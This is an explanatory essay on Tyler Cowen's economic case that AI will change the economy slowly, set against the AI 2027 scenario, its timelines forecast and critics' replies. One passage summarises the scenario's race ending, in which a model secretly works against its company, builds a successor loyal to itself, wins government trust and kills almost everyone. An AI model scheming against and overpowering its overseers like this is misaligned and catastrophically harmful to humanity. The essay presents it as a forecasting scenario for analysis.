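# Tyler Cowen's doubts about the pace of the AI 2027 scenario

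## What AI 2027 forecast and what Cowen said about it

On 3 April 2025, a small research group called the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario of the future of artificial intelligence. In the scenario, AI overtakes people at every kind of mental work by the end of 2027 and remakes the physical economy over the following two or three years. Tyler Cowen, an economist who teaches at George Mason University and co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, is enthusiastic about AI and thinks the systems are already remarkably good, but he expects them to take a long time to change the economy.

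Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, used to work at OpenAI. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a forecast of AI up to 2026 in which he correctly predicted export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. His co-authors on AI 2027 were Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and rewrote the team's material for general readers. In the scenario, they describe their goal as predictive accuracy. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

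### The storyline

AI 2027 is set mostly at a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which focuses on building AI that is good at AI research. Better AI speeds up the research, which in turn produces better AI. People call this loop an intelligence explosion. AI 2027 tracks it with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI help. The multiplier covers only algorithms, which the scenario assumes account for about half of all AI progress. The other half comes from adding computing power, which continues at its ordinary pace.

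In AI 2027, OpenBrain's multiplier on the pace of algorithmic progress reaches 1.5 in early 2026 and three in January 2027, with a model called Agent-2. Agent-3 follows in March 2027. It is the first superhuman coder, meaning an AI that does the coding work of the company's best engineer much faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which AI 2027 equates with 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times human speed. These copies raise the pace of algorithmic progress only about fourfold, because experiments still need computing time and extra coding brings diminishing returns. AI 2027 therefore does include bottlenecks in AI research, meaning steps that limit a whole process however fast the other steps become.

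After that the pace picks up. By August 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that beats the best people at every mental task in AI research, and by November it has one that beats them by a huge margin. Superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every mental task, arrives in December. The summary version of AI 2027 gives these three milestones multipliers of 25, 250 and 2,000.

The scenario splits into two endings in October 2027. A whistleblower has leaked a memo with evidence that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is secretly working against the company, and a joint committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. The AI designs a successor loyal to itself, gains the government's trust, and kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4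 to stop. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and rebuilds from models whose reasoning people can read, and the committee ends up controlling superintelligence.

In both endings, the United States and China set up special economic zones for robot factories in 2028, where AI directs production and the governments waive the usual rules. In the race ending, AI 2027 has the zones making a million new robots a month by the end of that year. The slowdown ending is a little faster: the two governments announce the zones in February 2028, and production is projected to reach a million a month by the middle of the year. The authors start from the American car industry, which builds about a million cars a month. Converting a tenth of its factories might give 100,000 robots a month, and those robots would then help build better factories. The authors think such an economy could double in size in about a year,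 while today's takes about twenty. They point out that a car factory already produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year, and that countries converted civilian factories to war production in the 1940s.

Up to December 2027, the advances in capability all happen inside one company, OpenBrain. It keeps Agent-2 to itself, so the intelligence explosion does not have to wait for customers to learn how to use its AI. OpenBrain does need outside supplies, chiefly chips, money and electricity (*AI 2027* puts its power demand at 6 gigawatts in 2026). From 2028 onward, the scenario also requires people to sell factories, ship machines, move workers and suspend regulations. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander summarised the result as a mostly automated economy by about 2029.

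AI 2027 includes friction in the wider world. In its 2026, the Pentagon's procurement rules slow its adoption of OpenBrain's models. In October 2027, AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, yet unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year. In 2028, new medicines still move slowly through the Food and Drug Administration. But the special economic zones remove much of this friction at once, and the growth figures for the robot economy depend heavily on them. Measurements of AI ability cannot show whether governments would create such zones, or do so within months, because that depends on politics.

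### The authors' own dates were later

The team set the scenario in 2027 because that was the single most likely year in their forecasts (the mode). The median, the date by which an event is as likely as not to have happened, was later because the forecasts had a long tail of late dates. Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working, and that other members, himself included, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Those members also expected automation to go more slowly than in the story. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario". In November 2025 the team added a note to the website to correct the misunderstanding that 2027 was their median estimate.

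The supporting calculations concern the superhuman coder, the event of March 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, gave separate estimates, alongside those of three professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch. Nikola Jurkovic works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Their medians in April 2025, with 80% ranges, were these:

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
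|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | none |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps method | 2028 (2025–after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026–after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026–after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027–after 2050) |

The last row allows for factors outside the two models, such as geopolitics and the economy. All the figures assume no catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious supply chain disruption.

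### How the timelines forecast works

The simpler method extends a trend METR found in the time horizons of AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In early 2025 the best public model had a horizon of about 15 minutes at 80% success. METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every three and a half months since 2024, though the faster figure is based on few data points. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of four and a half months.

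They then estimated how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's central guess was a month and a half of working time. Lifland's was ten years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* explains that he gave such long horizons because he doubted that METR's tidy test tasks represent real work well, so an AI might need a very long horizon on the tests to handle a few months of work on the job. Two small adjustments follow, one for making the AI fast and cheap enough and one for the lead that companies' internal models have over their public ones.

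The shape of the curve matters a great deal. Under ordinary exponential growth every doubling takes equally long. Under superexponential growth each doubling takes less time than the one before, and Lifland and Jurkovic gave this a probability of 45% and 40% respectively, with each doubling 10% shorter than the last. If the first doubling takes $d$ months and each later one takes a fraction $r$ of its predecessor's time, then $n$ doublings take

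$$T_n = d\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

months. Suppose the first doubling takes 6 months and each later one takes 10% less, so that the sequence runs 6, 5.4, 4.86 and so on. Ten doublings then take about 39 months, where steady growth would need 60. And because the terms shrink towards zero, infinitely many doublings take only $6/0.1 = 60$ months. In the month when steady growth has multiplied the horizon by 1,024, the superexponential curve has gone to infinity.

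With the forecast's own central values, going from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's month and a half takes about ten doublings, or 45 months if growth is steady and 29 if it accelerates. Reaching Lifland's ten years takes about sixteen doublings, or roughly 73 months if growth is steady and 37 if it accelerates. For Lifland, the choice of curve therefore makes a difference of about three years, before counting any speedup in research from AI.

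The AI Futures Project bases its case for acceleration partly on the faster trend since 2024 and partly on an argument about skills. People handle long projects by splitting them into stages, tracking progress and changing plans when something breaks. Someone who can do that for a year can probably do it for ten, so an AI that learns these general skills should find each further doubling easier. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't support 10% in particular, and METR itself noted that the fast progress of 2024 might be a one-off gain from easy improvements.

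Lifland put more weight on the other method, which fits an S-shaped curve to past scores on RE-Bench, a METR test of realistic AI research engineering tasks. The curve reaches roughly the level of the best human given eight hours per task in 2026. The forecasters then listed what would still separate such an AI from a superhuman coder and estimated each gap in months of progress at the 2024 rate. Lifland's central guesses included 18 months for handling longer tasks, 3 for large codebases, 6 for working without ready-made feedback, about 7 for cost and speed, and 5.5 for whatever he had not thought of. His gaps total about 42 months. FutureSearch's total about 75, mostly because its forecasters expected more trouble from missing feedback and from the unknown, which explains much of the difference between their date of 2032 and his of 2028.

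Both methods also include a speed-up from AI-assisted research. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic 5.5 times. The simulation raises the pace gradually towards that level as the milestone approaches, so each of the last "2024 months" takes much less than a calendar month. This speed-up, the early stage of the intelligence explosion, makes every forecast date earlier. The forecasters acknowledged in a disclaimer added in December 2025 that most of the inputs are informed guesses. Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, which moved his dates later.

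### Capability, diffusion and output

All of this modelling estimates only how fast AI's capability grows, and only up to a particular event inside an AI company. How fast AI spreads is a separate question. Economists call the spread of a technology through firms, governments and households diffusion, and it includes the changes in working practice that people need to make before the technology is much use to them. How fast output grows is a third question. A builder might adopt AI on the day of its release and use it to draft a planning application in a minute, but if the planning office still takes a year to decide, the house won't be built any sooner.

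The AI 2027 material and Cowen use "take-off" for different things, which are easy to confuse. In the AI 2027 material it means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Cowen means AI's effect on the economy. Someone could accept every date in the scenario up to December 2027 and still find the robot factories of 2028 absurd, or could think the dates far too early but agree that superintelligence, whenever it came, would transform the economy in a couple of years.

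### What Cowen wrote in 2025

Cowen set out his general position in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025), published on 3 February 2025, two months before AI 2027 appeared. He began with the large share of the economy that is inefficient, slow to respond and often governmental, which he did not expect to adopt AI quickly or use it well.

On 16 April, thirteen days after the scenario came out, OpenAI released its o3 model. In Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), Cowen declared it artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most mental work. He added that AGI is not much of a social event in itself: "It still will take us a long time to use it properly." He did not expect securities prices to move much, since markets had already priced in rapid progress. The post does not mention AI 2027. In a follow-up,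 which New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025) quoted on 17 April, he said even more bluntly that o3 was superior to people on a vast array of topics, but granted that some simple questions could trick it.

These posts make it hard to describe Cowen as a sceptic about AI itself. In the scenario, OpenBrain announces AGI in July 2027, but Cowen was ready to call o3 AGI more than two years earlier. His standard was much looser, though. He relied on his experience of asking o3 lots of questions and dismissed benchmarks, whereas the AI 2027 milestones require an AI to do specific jobs better than the best people.

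Cowen did name AI 2027 in June, in the Marginal Revolution post *Modeling errors in AI doom circles*. He endorsed a long critique of the timelines forecast, written by a blogger called titotal, and took the episode as support for his standing demand for peer review and formal modelling. The complaint is about the model of capability growth, and the post does not discuss diffusion.

In July he returned to the economy, quoting an article in *The Economist* that had quoted him. According to Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), he thought that the stronger AI becomes, the more the weaknesses of everything else hold it back. He listed energy, human stupidity, regulation, data and slow institutions as possible weaknesses.

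Only one of these five posts addresses AI 2027, and it leaves out Cowen's main argument, which is about diffusion. He makes that argument in other posts, about AI in general, so applying it to the scenario is an inference. The inference is natural, since the scenario's special economic zones of 2028 are meant to get around regulation and slow institutions, but Cowen did not draw it in any of the five posts.

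## Cowen's case for slow change, February 2025

Cowen wrote his February post as nine numbered points, and in the last he said that none of them came from pessimism about AI models. He bases his view of the technology on a weighted average of what he hears, often from people in the field. He had already made most of the arguments to Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who expects far larger effects from AI, in an interview published in January 2025. He complained in the interview that most economists fail to see the promise of strong AI, and said he wouldn't be shocked if a model regularly beat human experts at economics questions within three years. He told Patel that his rule is to trust AI experts about AI, and to trust people who study how technologies spread about how fast AI will spread.

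### Cost disease

The post begins with cost disease, which the economists William Baumol and William Bowen developed as an idea in the 1960s. A string quartet takes as many hours to perform today as it did two centuries ago, but musicians' pay has to keep roughly in step with pay elsewhere, or they will find other jobs. So as factories become more productive, concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep buying about as many tickets, a growing share of their spending goes to the sector whose productivity has grown least.

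Cowen thinks this has been going on for as long as there has been an American economy, and that AI will push it further by making the things it does well cheap. To show how slowly the remaining sectors change, he suggests sitting in on a university's faculty senate meeting. He guessed to Patel that government consumption makes up 18% of the economy, healthcare almost 20%, and education 6 or 7%, and that non-profit organisations bring the total to half. These categories overlap (a public school is both government and education, and many American hospitals are non-profits), so the real share is probably smaller. He thought organisations that fail to use AI would take about 30 years to disappear and be replaced.

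The mechanism has historical support. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites work by Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, who found in American data that uneven innovation across sectors has slowed overall productivity growth.

But Cowen forecasts that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth, and a slow half of the economy isn't enough to explain a forecast that low. Suppose one half keeps growing at 2% a year while AI raises growth in the other half to 10%. The whole economy then grows at 6% in the first year, and cost disease gradually lowers that rate. In the worst case for growth, people consume the output of the two halves in fixed proportions, so workers have to move into the slow half. Even then, growth is about 3.4% after 20 years and takes about 36 years to fall to 2.5%. For growth to be 2.5% from the start, the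 fast half would have to grow at only 3%. Cowen therefore needs further reasons why even the sectors that adopt AI eagerly would gain so little.

Patel objected that cost disease depends on a shortage of workers. A barber's wages rise because he could earn more in a more productive trade, but AI could give every barbershop a thousand times as many workers. Cowen answered that cost disease is one case of a more general principle, that production needs several inputs. When intelligence becomes plentiful, the other inputs limit output more, and extra intelligence is worth less.

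### Bottlenecks

His best-known example is medicine. If AI produces good drug ideas ten times as fast but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs no faster, Cowen expects the rate of approval to determine how quickly new drugs become available. He also lists bottlenecks that aren't regulatory, such as slow adopters, a shortage of energy, and people in the workplace who hate AI. In the interview he pointed out to Patel that most of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, although the intelligence needed to supply it isn't scarce. He expects opposition to grow once AI visibly changes how people live, partly from parents who brought up their children for a different kind of world. He had no prediction about whether that opposition would succeed.

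The drug example is stricter than it needs to be. With ten times as many ideas, companies could send only the best tenth into trials, and the approved drugs would be better even if there were no more of them. Cowen told Patel that a drug that used to take 20 years might take 10. If trials and approval account for those 10 years, even instant discovery could at most halve the total (a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law), though that would still be a large gain.

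*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments on both sides, calls it unclear whether the bottlenecks would last long, because that might require prolonged and widespread regulation despite potentially enormous gains from using AI more. The special economic zones in AI 2027 are an example of governments loosening regulation. But large gains may not be enough to overcome the bottlenecks, just as they have not been enough to bring clean water to everyone.

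### The O-ring model

In 1986 a rubber seal called an O-ring failed on the space shuttle Challenger and destroyed the whole craft. The economist Michael Kremer named a model of production after it in 1993, and *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) credits him with the first formal version of the weak-link idea in economics. In his model, the quality of each step multiplies the quality of the others. For a product with ten steps,

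$$Y = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_{10}$$

where each $q$ lies between 0 and 1. Ten steps of quality 0.9 give 0.35. Suppose AI takes over nine of them and raises each to 0.99, while a person still does the tenth at 0.9. The result is 0.82. If a later AI does its nine steps perfectly, the result rises only to 0.90, because the human step sets a ceiling.

Cowen uses the model to argue that people will soon be the worst performers wherever AI is meant to excel, and that working with people will waste much of later models' extra intelligence. He told his readers that they aren't smart enough to notice directly how much better OpenAI's o5 would be than its o3. The step from 0.82 to 0.90 fits that claim well, but the step from 0.35 to 0.82 doesn't, since the first AI more than doubled the value of the product.

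Cowen's wording describes a harsher model than Kremer's. He says that in some settings the worst performer sets the overall level, as when a basketball team's weakest defender lets his opponent keep taking open shots. If output equals the quality of the worst step, it starts at 0.9 in the example and stays there however much the other nine steps improve. Some work may be like that, but Kremer's formula doesn't imply it.

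The ceiling also disappears if AI takes over the human step. Under Kremer's formula, the incentive to do this grows as AI improves. With the other nine steps at 0.9, raising the human step by 0.01 adds less than 0.004 to the result, but with the others perfect it adds the full 0.01. The economist Luis Garicano described this sequence in customer support to Epoch AI, a research group. Chatbots first suggested answers to junior staff, who did a little better with them. Because many of the questions are common and repetitive, support is now one of the areas where firms can remove the person early.

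Cowen makes an exception for specialised calculations in which the machine doesn't have to work with people. This exception matters a lot for AI 2027, because the scenario's fast progress in 2027 comes from AIs working mostly with other AIs inside one company, before the technology has spread.

### Intelligence and wages

Another reason Cowen doubts that more intelligence means much more output is that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more. Patel argued the opposite with a calculation inspired by Alex Tabarrok, Cowen's co-writer at Marginal Revolution. If one in a thousand of America's 164 million workers is a genius, the country has 164,000 geniuses spread across all its industries, and AI could supply a thousand times more. Cowen replied that success takes a combination of eight or nine strengths, and IQ is only one of them. When Patel said that AIs would also be conscientious,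 Cowen agreed but still expected only half a percentage point of extra growth.

Wages are weak evidence for slow change. They measure what a worker is paid, and inventors often capture little of what their inventions are worth to everyone else. Wage data also cover only human levels of ability. Cowen anticipated this second objection and answered it with the O-ring model, so the strength of his wage argument for superhuman AI depends on that model.

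In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) later drew a different lesson from O-ring production. He argued that the very best people produce a disproportionate share of the value in office work, so comparing AI with the median worker exaggerates what it can contribute. He expects the effect to be explosive once models match the best people.

### What growth models add

How much a bottleneck costs depends on how easily people can make do with something else. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which is low when two inputs are hard to swap. In the standard formula, if AI makes free and unlimited a set of inputs that accounts for a share $s$ of costs, and $\sigma$ is below 1, output rises by a factor of

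$$(1-s)^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

When $s = 0.5$, output can at most rise by 19% if the elasticity is 0.2, double if it is 0.5, and grow 16-fold if it is 0.8. If it is 1 or above, output has no limit.

The growth economist Charles Jones reached the same 19% in an illustrative calculation in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) cites it as a reason to expect modest effects for a decade or two, even if AI advances quickly. The figure depends on the assumption that other inputs are very poor substitutes. The 2023 review, *Explosive growth from AI automation*, makes the same criticism of many arguments against explosive growth, and puts the chance of such growth by the end of the century at about 50% if AI automates nearly everything.

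Nobody knows the right elasticity for an economy full of AI, or whether it would stay constant. *GATE* (2025), a detailed growth model of automation, uses a single constant for how well human and AI labour complement each other, and its creators acknowledge that the real pattern is more complex and likely to change. The model did not yet include rules that stop AI from doing certain jobs, such as a judge's. According to the literature survey in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), most work on weak links finds that they restrain growth, but in one recent model runaway growth is still possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

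Cowen distrusts the standard growth models altogether. He compares AI to Star Trek technology that has fallen into the backyard, and says the real issue is how long people will take to fit it in with everything else they do. This is a fair reason to ignore a model that predicts explosive growth, but it also leaves him without a model for his own estimate.

### The electricity precedent

New technologies have usually spread more slowly than even well-informed observers expected, and Cowen notes that electricity arguably took up to forty years. He expects AI to spread faster, but doesn't say by how much. He told Patel that people in the San Francisco Bay Area overrate intelligence, and that nobody had built a real model to show why diffusion should speed up.

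The precedent is imperfect because electricity could not help anyone install it. A factory owner had to find engineers, redesign the building and retrain the staff. A sufficiently capable AI could do part of that work itself. In December 2025, Patel dismissed slow diffusion as "cope", meaning an excuse for models that can't yet do most jobs. He argued that a truly human-like AI would be easier to bring into a company than a new employee, because it could read all the company's files in minutes and a manager who had found a good one could run another copy. He quoted the AI safety writer Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled immigrants manage to fit into an economy straight away.

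The comparison with immigrants works better for some jobs than for others. A programmer can start within days, but a foreign surgeon usually has to requalify before operating in the United States, and adding staff does not by itself shorten a clinical trial. Patel and Cowen also have different AI systems in mind. Cowen was willing to call o3 AGI, while Patel reserves the term for a system that could do 95% of knowledge work, which he expected to take another decade or two. Both therefore expected the models of 2025 to change the economy slowly, but they disagree about what a much better model would do.

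### Two per cent growth and the half-point guess

Cowen finds it remarkable that growth in North America has so seldom strayed far from 2% a year, and he admits he can't fully explain it. He advises anyone who can't explain it not to be confident in a forecast far from that figure. Conversable Economist reports Jones's evidence that American income per person has grown at about 2% a year on average since 1870, a period that saw the arrival of electric light, antibiotics and the internet. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet the growth rate didn't change. All those inventions may have been needed just to keep growth at 2%. If so, AI may be the next invention that keeps it there.

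Cowen's post mentions the year 1600, but income per person can't have grown at 2% a year for that long. Counting back at that rate from about $85,000 today gives about $19 a year for an inhabitant of North America in 1600. Growth must have sped up at some point. A commenter on Byrnes's essay *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* had this in mind when complaining that economists tend to look back only a century or so. Patel also raised China, which grew at around 10% a year for decades. Cowen answered that it started from about $200 per head. China's growth shows that people and institutions can absorb change at that pace, but not that a rich country could grow as fast, because poor countries can copy what richer ones have already worked out.

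Against this background, Cowen's own forecast is half a percentage point of extra growth a year, which he calls "very much a guess". He has kept to it: the description of a later keynote, posted in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), gives it as growth rising from about 2% to about 2.5%. After 30 years the difference is

$$\left(\frac{1.025}{1.02}\right)^{30} \approx 1.16$$

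so the economy is about 16% larger than it would have been. It would take about 36 years to add up to Jones's 19%.

Cowen told Patel that an extra half a point of annual growth would transform the entire world over 30 or 40 years, though people would hardly notice it in any one year. The second claim is easier to accept than the first. After 30 years, the economy would be 16% larger than without the extra growth, a size it would otherwise have reached after about 37 years. If AI transforms the world on this forecast, most of the change will have to be in things that GDP measures badly, such as longer and healthier lives.

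### What market prices imply

Cowen's remaining argument is that investors know about AI and that prices do not forecast a rapid transformation. In the interview he called real interest rates and share prices "startlingly normal". His blog had featured the argument about interest rates two years earlier, when Marginal Revolution's *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023) presented an essay by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either belief should push interest rates up. In its simplest form,

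$$r = \rho + \gamma g + p$$

where $r$ is the real interest rate, $\rho$ is impatience, $g$ is expected growth in consumption, $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and $p$ is the yearly chance of an event that makes savings worthless. Real rates over 30 to 50 years were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong about it. Cowen takes the first view, but the argument doesn't rule out the second, and investors have no earlier case of superintelligence to learn from.

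Other economists have questioned whether rates would rise at all. A month before Cowen's post, Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) carried Nicholas Decker's objection that if AI mainly creates better goods, a dollar may buy more satisfaction in the future than it does now, so people would save more and rates would fall. In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, expecting transformative AI could push rates up well before it arrived (Maresca 2025). But in the model in his later paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero.

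Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, studied how investors in American government bonds reacted around the dates of 15 AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and stayed down for at least 15 trading days. In a simple model like the one above, this means investors came to expect slower growth, or thought both catastrophe and limitless abundance less likely. That would support Cowen's view. In Maresca's later model, though, the same fall could mean investors had come to expect more from AI. Fifteen events is also a small sample, and other news reached the bond market in the same weeks.

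Even if the simple model is right, long-term yields are weak evidence about outcomes that investors think possible but unlikely. Suppose they see a one-in-five chance that growth will run at 11% for 30 years, and otherwise expect 2%. With $\gamma = 1$ and no impatience, a 30-year bond would yield about 2.7%, compared with 2% if they ruled out the boom. The difference is small because an extra dollar is worth little in a future where everyone is rich. Normal yields in early 2025 were therefore reasonable evidence that investors didn't think explosive growth was the most likely outcome, but they didn't show that investors had ruled it out.

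## Replies and the dispute over the forecasting model, April to July 2025

Most of the bottlenecks Cowen lists, such as drug regulators and slow public institutions, lie outside the AI industry. The AI 2027 team doesn't seem to have replied directly to his case for slow diffusion. Its main answer to other critics who make similar arguments is that an intelligence explosion could start and finish inside a company before AI has to get past any of these bottlenecks.

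### Research before diffusion

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, prompted the clearest version. On 7 April 2025, four days after AI 2027 appeared, he published an essay arguing that very fast AI progress slows itself down. He argued that nimble start-ups turn into service providers for big companies, the chips that run AI for customers are no longer available for research, and the public turns against the technology.

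The AI 2027 team responded in a round-up of reactions on its blog. They agreed that these effects are real and important, but in their scenario most of the development happens before AI has spread much further than it had by 2025. Leicht had predicted this reply and argued that progress towards superintelligence needs ever more money, chips and electricity. He thought investors and governments would keep committing more only if they saw AI succeeding in the market.

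The authors countered that the explosion would take only about a year, and that private demonstrations would keep investors paying for that long. They pointed to Safe Superintelligence, a start-up valued at $30 billion that had never made a product. They argued that companies would have more freedom to choose what to release, without having to work in complete secrecy.

That example shows that investors will back a promise, though a valuation isn't cash, and a small research company spends far less than OpenBrain would. The reply also covers only the year of the explosion. AI companies have to fund the years before it too, and for that they probably do need customers, or at least investors who expect customers. Leicht's argument is therefore a stronger reason to think the explosion might start late than to think it would stall halfway.

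The team treated other economic obstacles as small delays. The analyst Azeem Azhar had estimated that American tariffs could make an advanced AI data centre 15–17% more expensive. The team answered that the computing power behind the largest AI model grows about fourfold a year. At that pace, a 17% rise in costs cancels about six weeks of growth. This reasoning works for obstacles that make AI more expensive, but not for the sort Cowen has in mind, such as a clinical trial that takes years whatever the budget.

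Kokotajlo and Alexander had faced related doubts on launch day, when Patel interviewed them in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*. Patel said that each step since GPT-4 had been harder than the strongest optimists expected, and that call centre workers still had their jobs. Kokotajlo replied that most observers had underestimated both technical progress and diffusion. He cited the economist Robin Hanson, who had bet that AI revenue would stay below a billion dollars. Alexander said the scenario concentrates on coding because he thinks coding starts the intelligence explosion. He argued that if AI coders speed up research enough, that research can deal with whatever AI still can't do.

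Patel also asked why models that had read almost everything hadn't combined known facts into even one new discovery, as a researcher once did by linking magnesium deficiency to migraine. Alexander thought people rarely do this either. Hardly anyone notices that "happy", "hapless" and "perhaps" share a root until they read it in an etymology dictionary, and there are too many pairs of facts to search without good hunches about where to look. Kokotajlo added that nobody had trained the models to make such connections. Both answers are about whether AI can come up with scientific ideas, but in Cowen's drug example it already can, and the delay comes afterwards.

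In episode 50 of the AXRP podcast, Lifland argued to Daniel Filan (2026) that if one country doesn't put AI in charge of a rapid industrial build-up, another will, and will then overpower it. This could explain why the United States and China might waive their rules for robot factories, but it gives them much less reason to speed up change in hospitals or universities, where moving slowly doesn't put a country in the same danger.

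### Amdahl's law inside an AI company

Steve Newman, a software engineer, questioned whether research could speed up so much even inside AI companies. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), he collected AI 2027's median estimates of how long people would need for each stage after the superhuman coder, without help from AI or extra computing power. The first three columns below come from those estimates. The last column assumes that the speed-up grows smoothly from one level to the next.

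| Stage | Years for people alone | Speed-up from AI | Resulting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 | 5 to 25 times | 4 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 times | 3.5 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 times | 2 months |

Newman noted that adding medians isn't strictly valid, but the total still indicates the right scale. About 117 years of work fit into nine and a half months, close to the scenario's interval from March to December 2027. That is an average speed-up of nearly 150 times. The team's blog, summarising Newman's objection, put the required speed-up at 250 times.

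Amdahl's law says how much a leftover slow part matters. If a share $u$ of the work stays at its old pace and the rest goes $s$ times faster, the overall speed-up is

$$S = \frac{1}{u + (1-u)/s}$$

which stays below $1/u$ however large $s$ becomes. If 5% of the work can't go faster, the overall gain is less than 20 times, and a century of research takes more than five years. Newman's own example was milder. He imagined 200 activities, ten of which AI barely helps with, and supposed that those ten make up 1% of the work. That limits the gain to 100 times. On the figures in the table, it would stretch nine and a half months to about two years, which is still extremely fast. The objection therefore depends a great deal on the size of the leftover part, and nobody had measured it.

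The AI 2027 forecast had already argued that an AI that chose much better experiments could more than double the pace of research, even if running the experiments, which takes half of the researchers' time, went no faster. Newman replied that AI research also involves many other tasks, including cleaning data, designing tests and managing training runs, and that choosing good experiments is an advanced skill that AI would probably acquire late.

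Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought Newman had misread the milestones. A superhuman AI researcher, by definition, can do everything the best human researcher does, about 30 times faster. So even if the AI is only as good as a person at Newman's ten awkward activities, it does them 30 times faster, and the limit rises from 100 to 3,000. Greenblatt compared this with pure mathematics, which needs hardly any equipment. He would expect progress there to be more than a thousand times faster if there were a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all running at a thousand times human speed.

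Greenblatt said that a good objection would have to be about computing power, because experiments take chips and faster thinking doesn't make more of them. He guessed that the best employee at an AI company gets about ten times as much out of a given amount of computing as the median one. An AI twice that far ahead of the best employee might then get a hundred times as much as that employee. He considered this extrapolation reasonable because he saw no sign of the gains levelling off within the human range, but it is still a guess, since nobody has observed performance beyond that range. Although the AI 2027 team endorsed his reply, Greenblatt thought their speed-ups were too high and their estimates of how long people working alone would take were too long. He expected a somewhat slower intelligence explosion, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

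In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman conceded the main point and withdrew his expectation that Amdahl's law would limit progress once each milestone had arrived. But he added that the broad definitions may mean the milestones themselves take longer to reach, because an AI with no weak spots that matter is close to being superhuman at everything, and companies have to build the first one without its help. Lifland had made a similar point in the discussion. He didn't expect AI to automate coding projects that last months much earlier than other work of that kind, because they involve so much vague judgement.

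The exchange repeats the argument over Cowen's O-ring model on a smaller scale. Newman pointed to a weak link, and Greenblatt answered that AI would have replaced it by then. Philip, the host of the YouTube channel AI Explained, argued that specialist firms own data that AI would need to excel in their fields, and that they know its value and would ration it. Newman's remaining doubts also included limited supplies of data and human experts. If they are right, OpenBrain would have to negotiate with slower outsiders for data and expertise during its intelligence explosion.

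### titotal's critique of the timelines forecast

In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a detailed critique of the code behind the first part of the forecast, which covers progress up to the superhuman coder. He mainly criticized the superexponential curve, to which the forecasters had given a weight of roughly 40%. With their first doubling time of 4.5 months, the curve reaches infinity after 45 months, whatever the starting point.

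Another critic, Peter Johnson, had already shown how odd this is by changing the simulation's starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. That adds about 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a steady 4.5 months each. The simulation still gave 2026 as the most likely date for a superhuman coder, with a median of 2035.

The AI 2027 forecasters admitted that they had built the curve in a "quick-and-dirty" way and said it was never meant for such starting points. Their longer reply that December, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, says that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because they think doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, not simply as time passes. That is a fair answer to the nanosecond test, but it doesn't justify the 10% figure, and they acknowledged choosing the function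 mainly for its simplicity.

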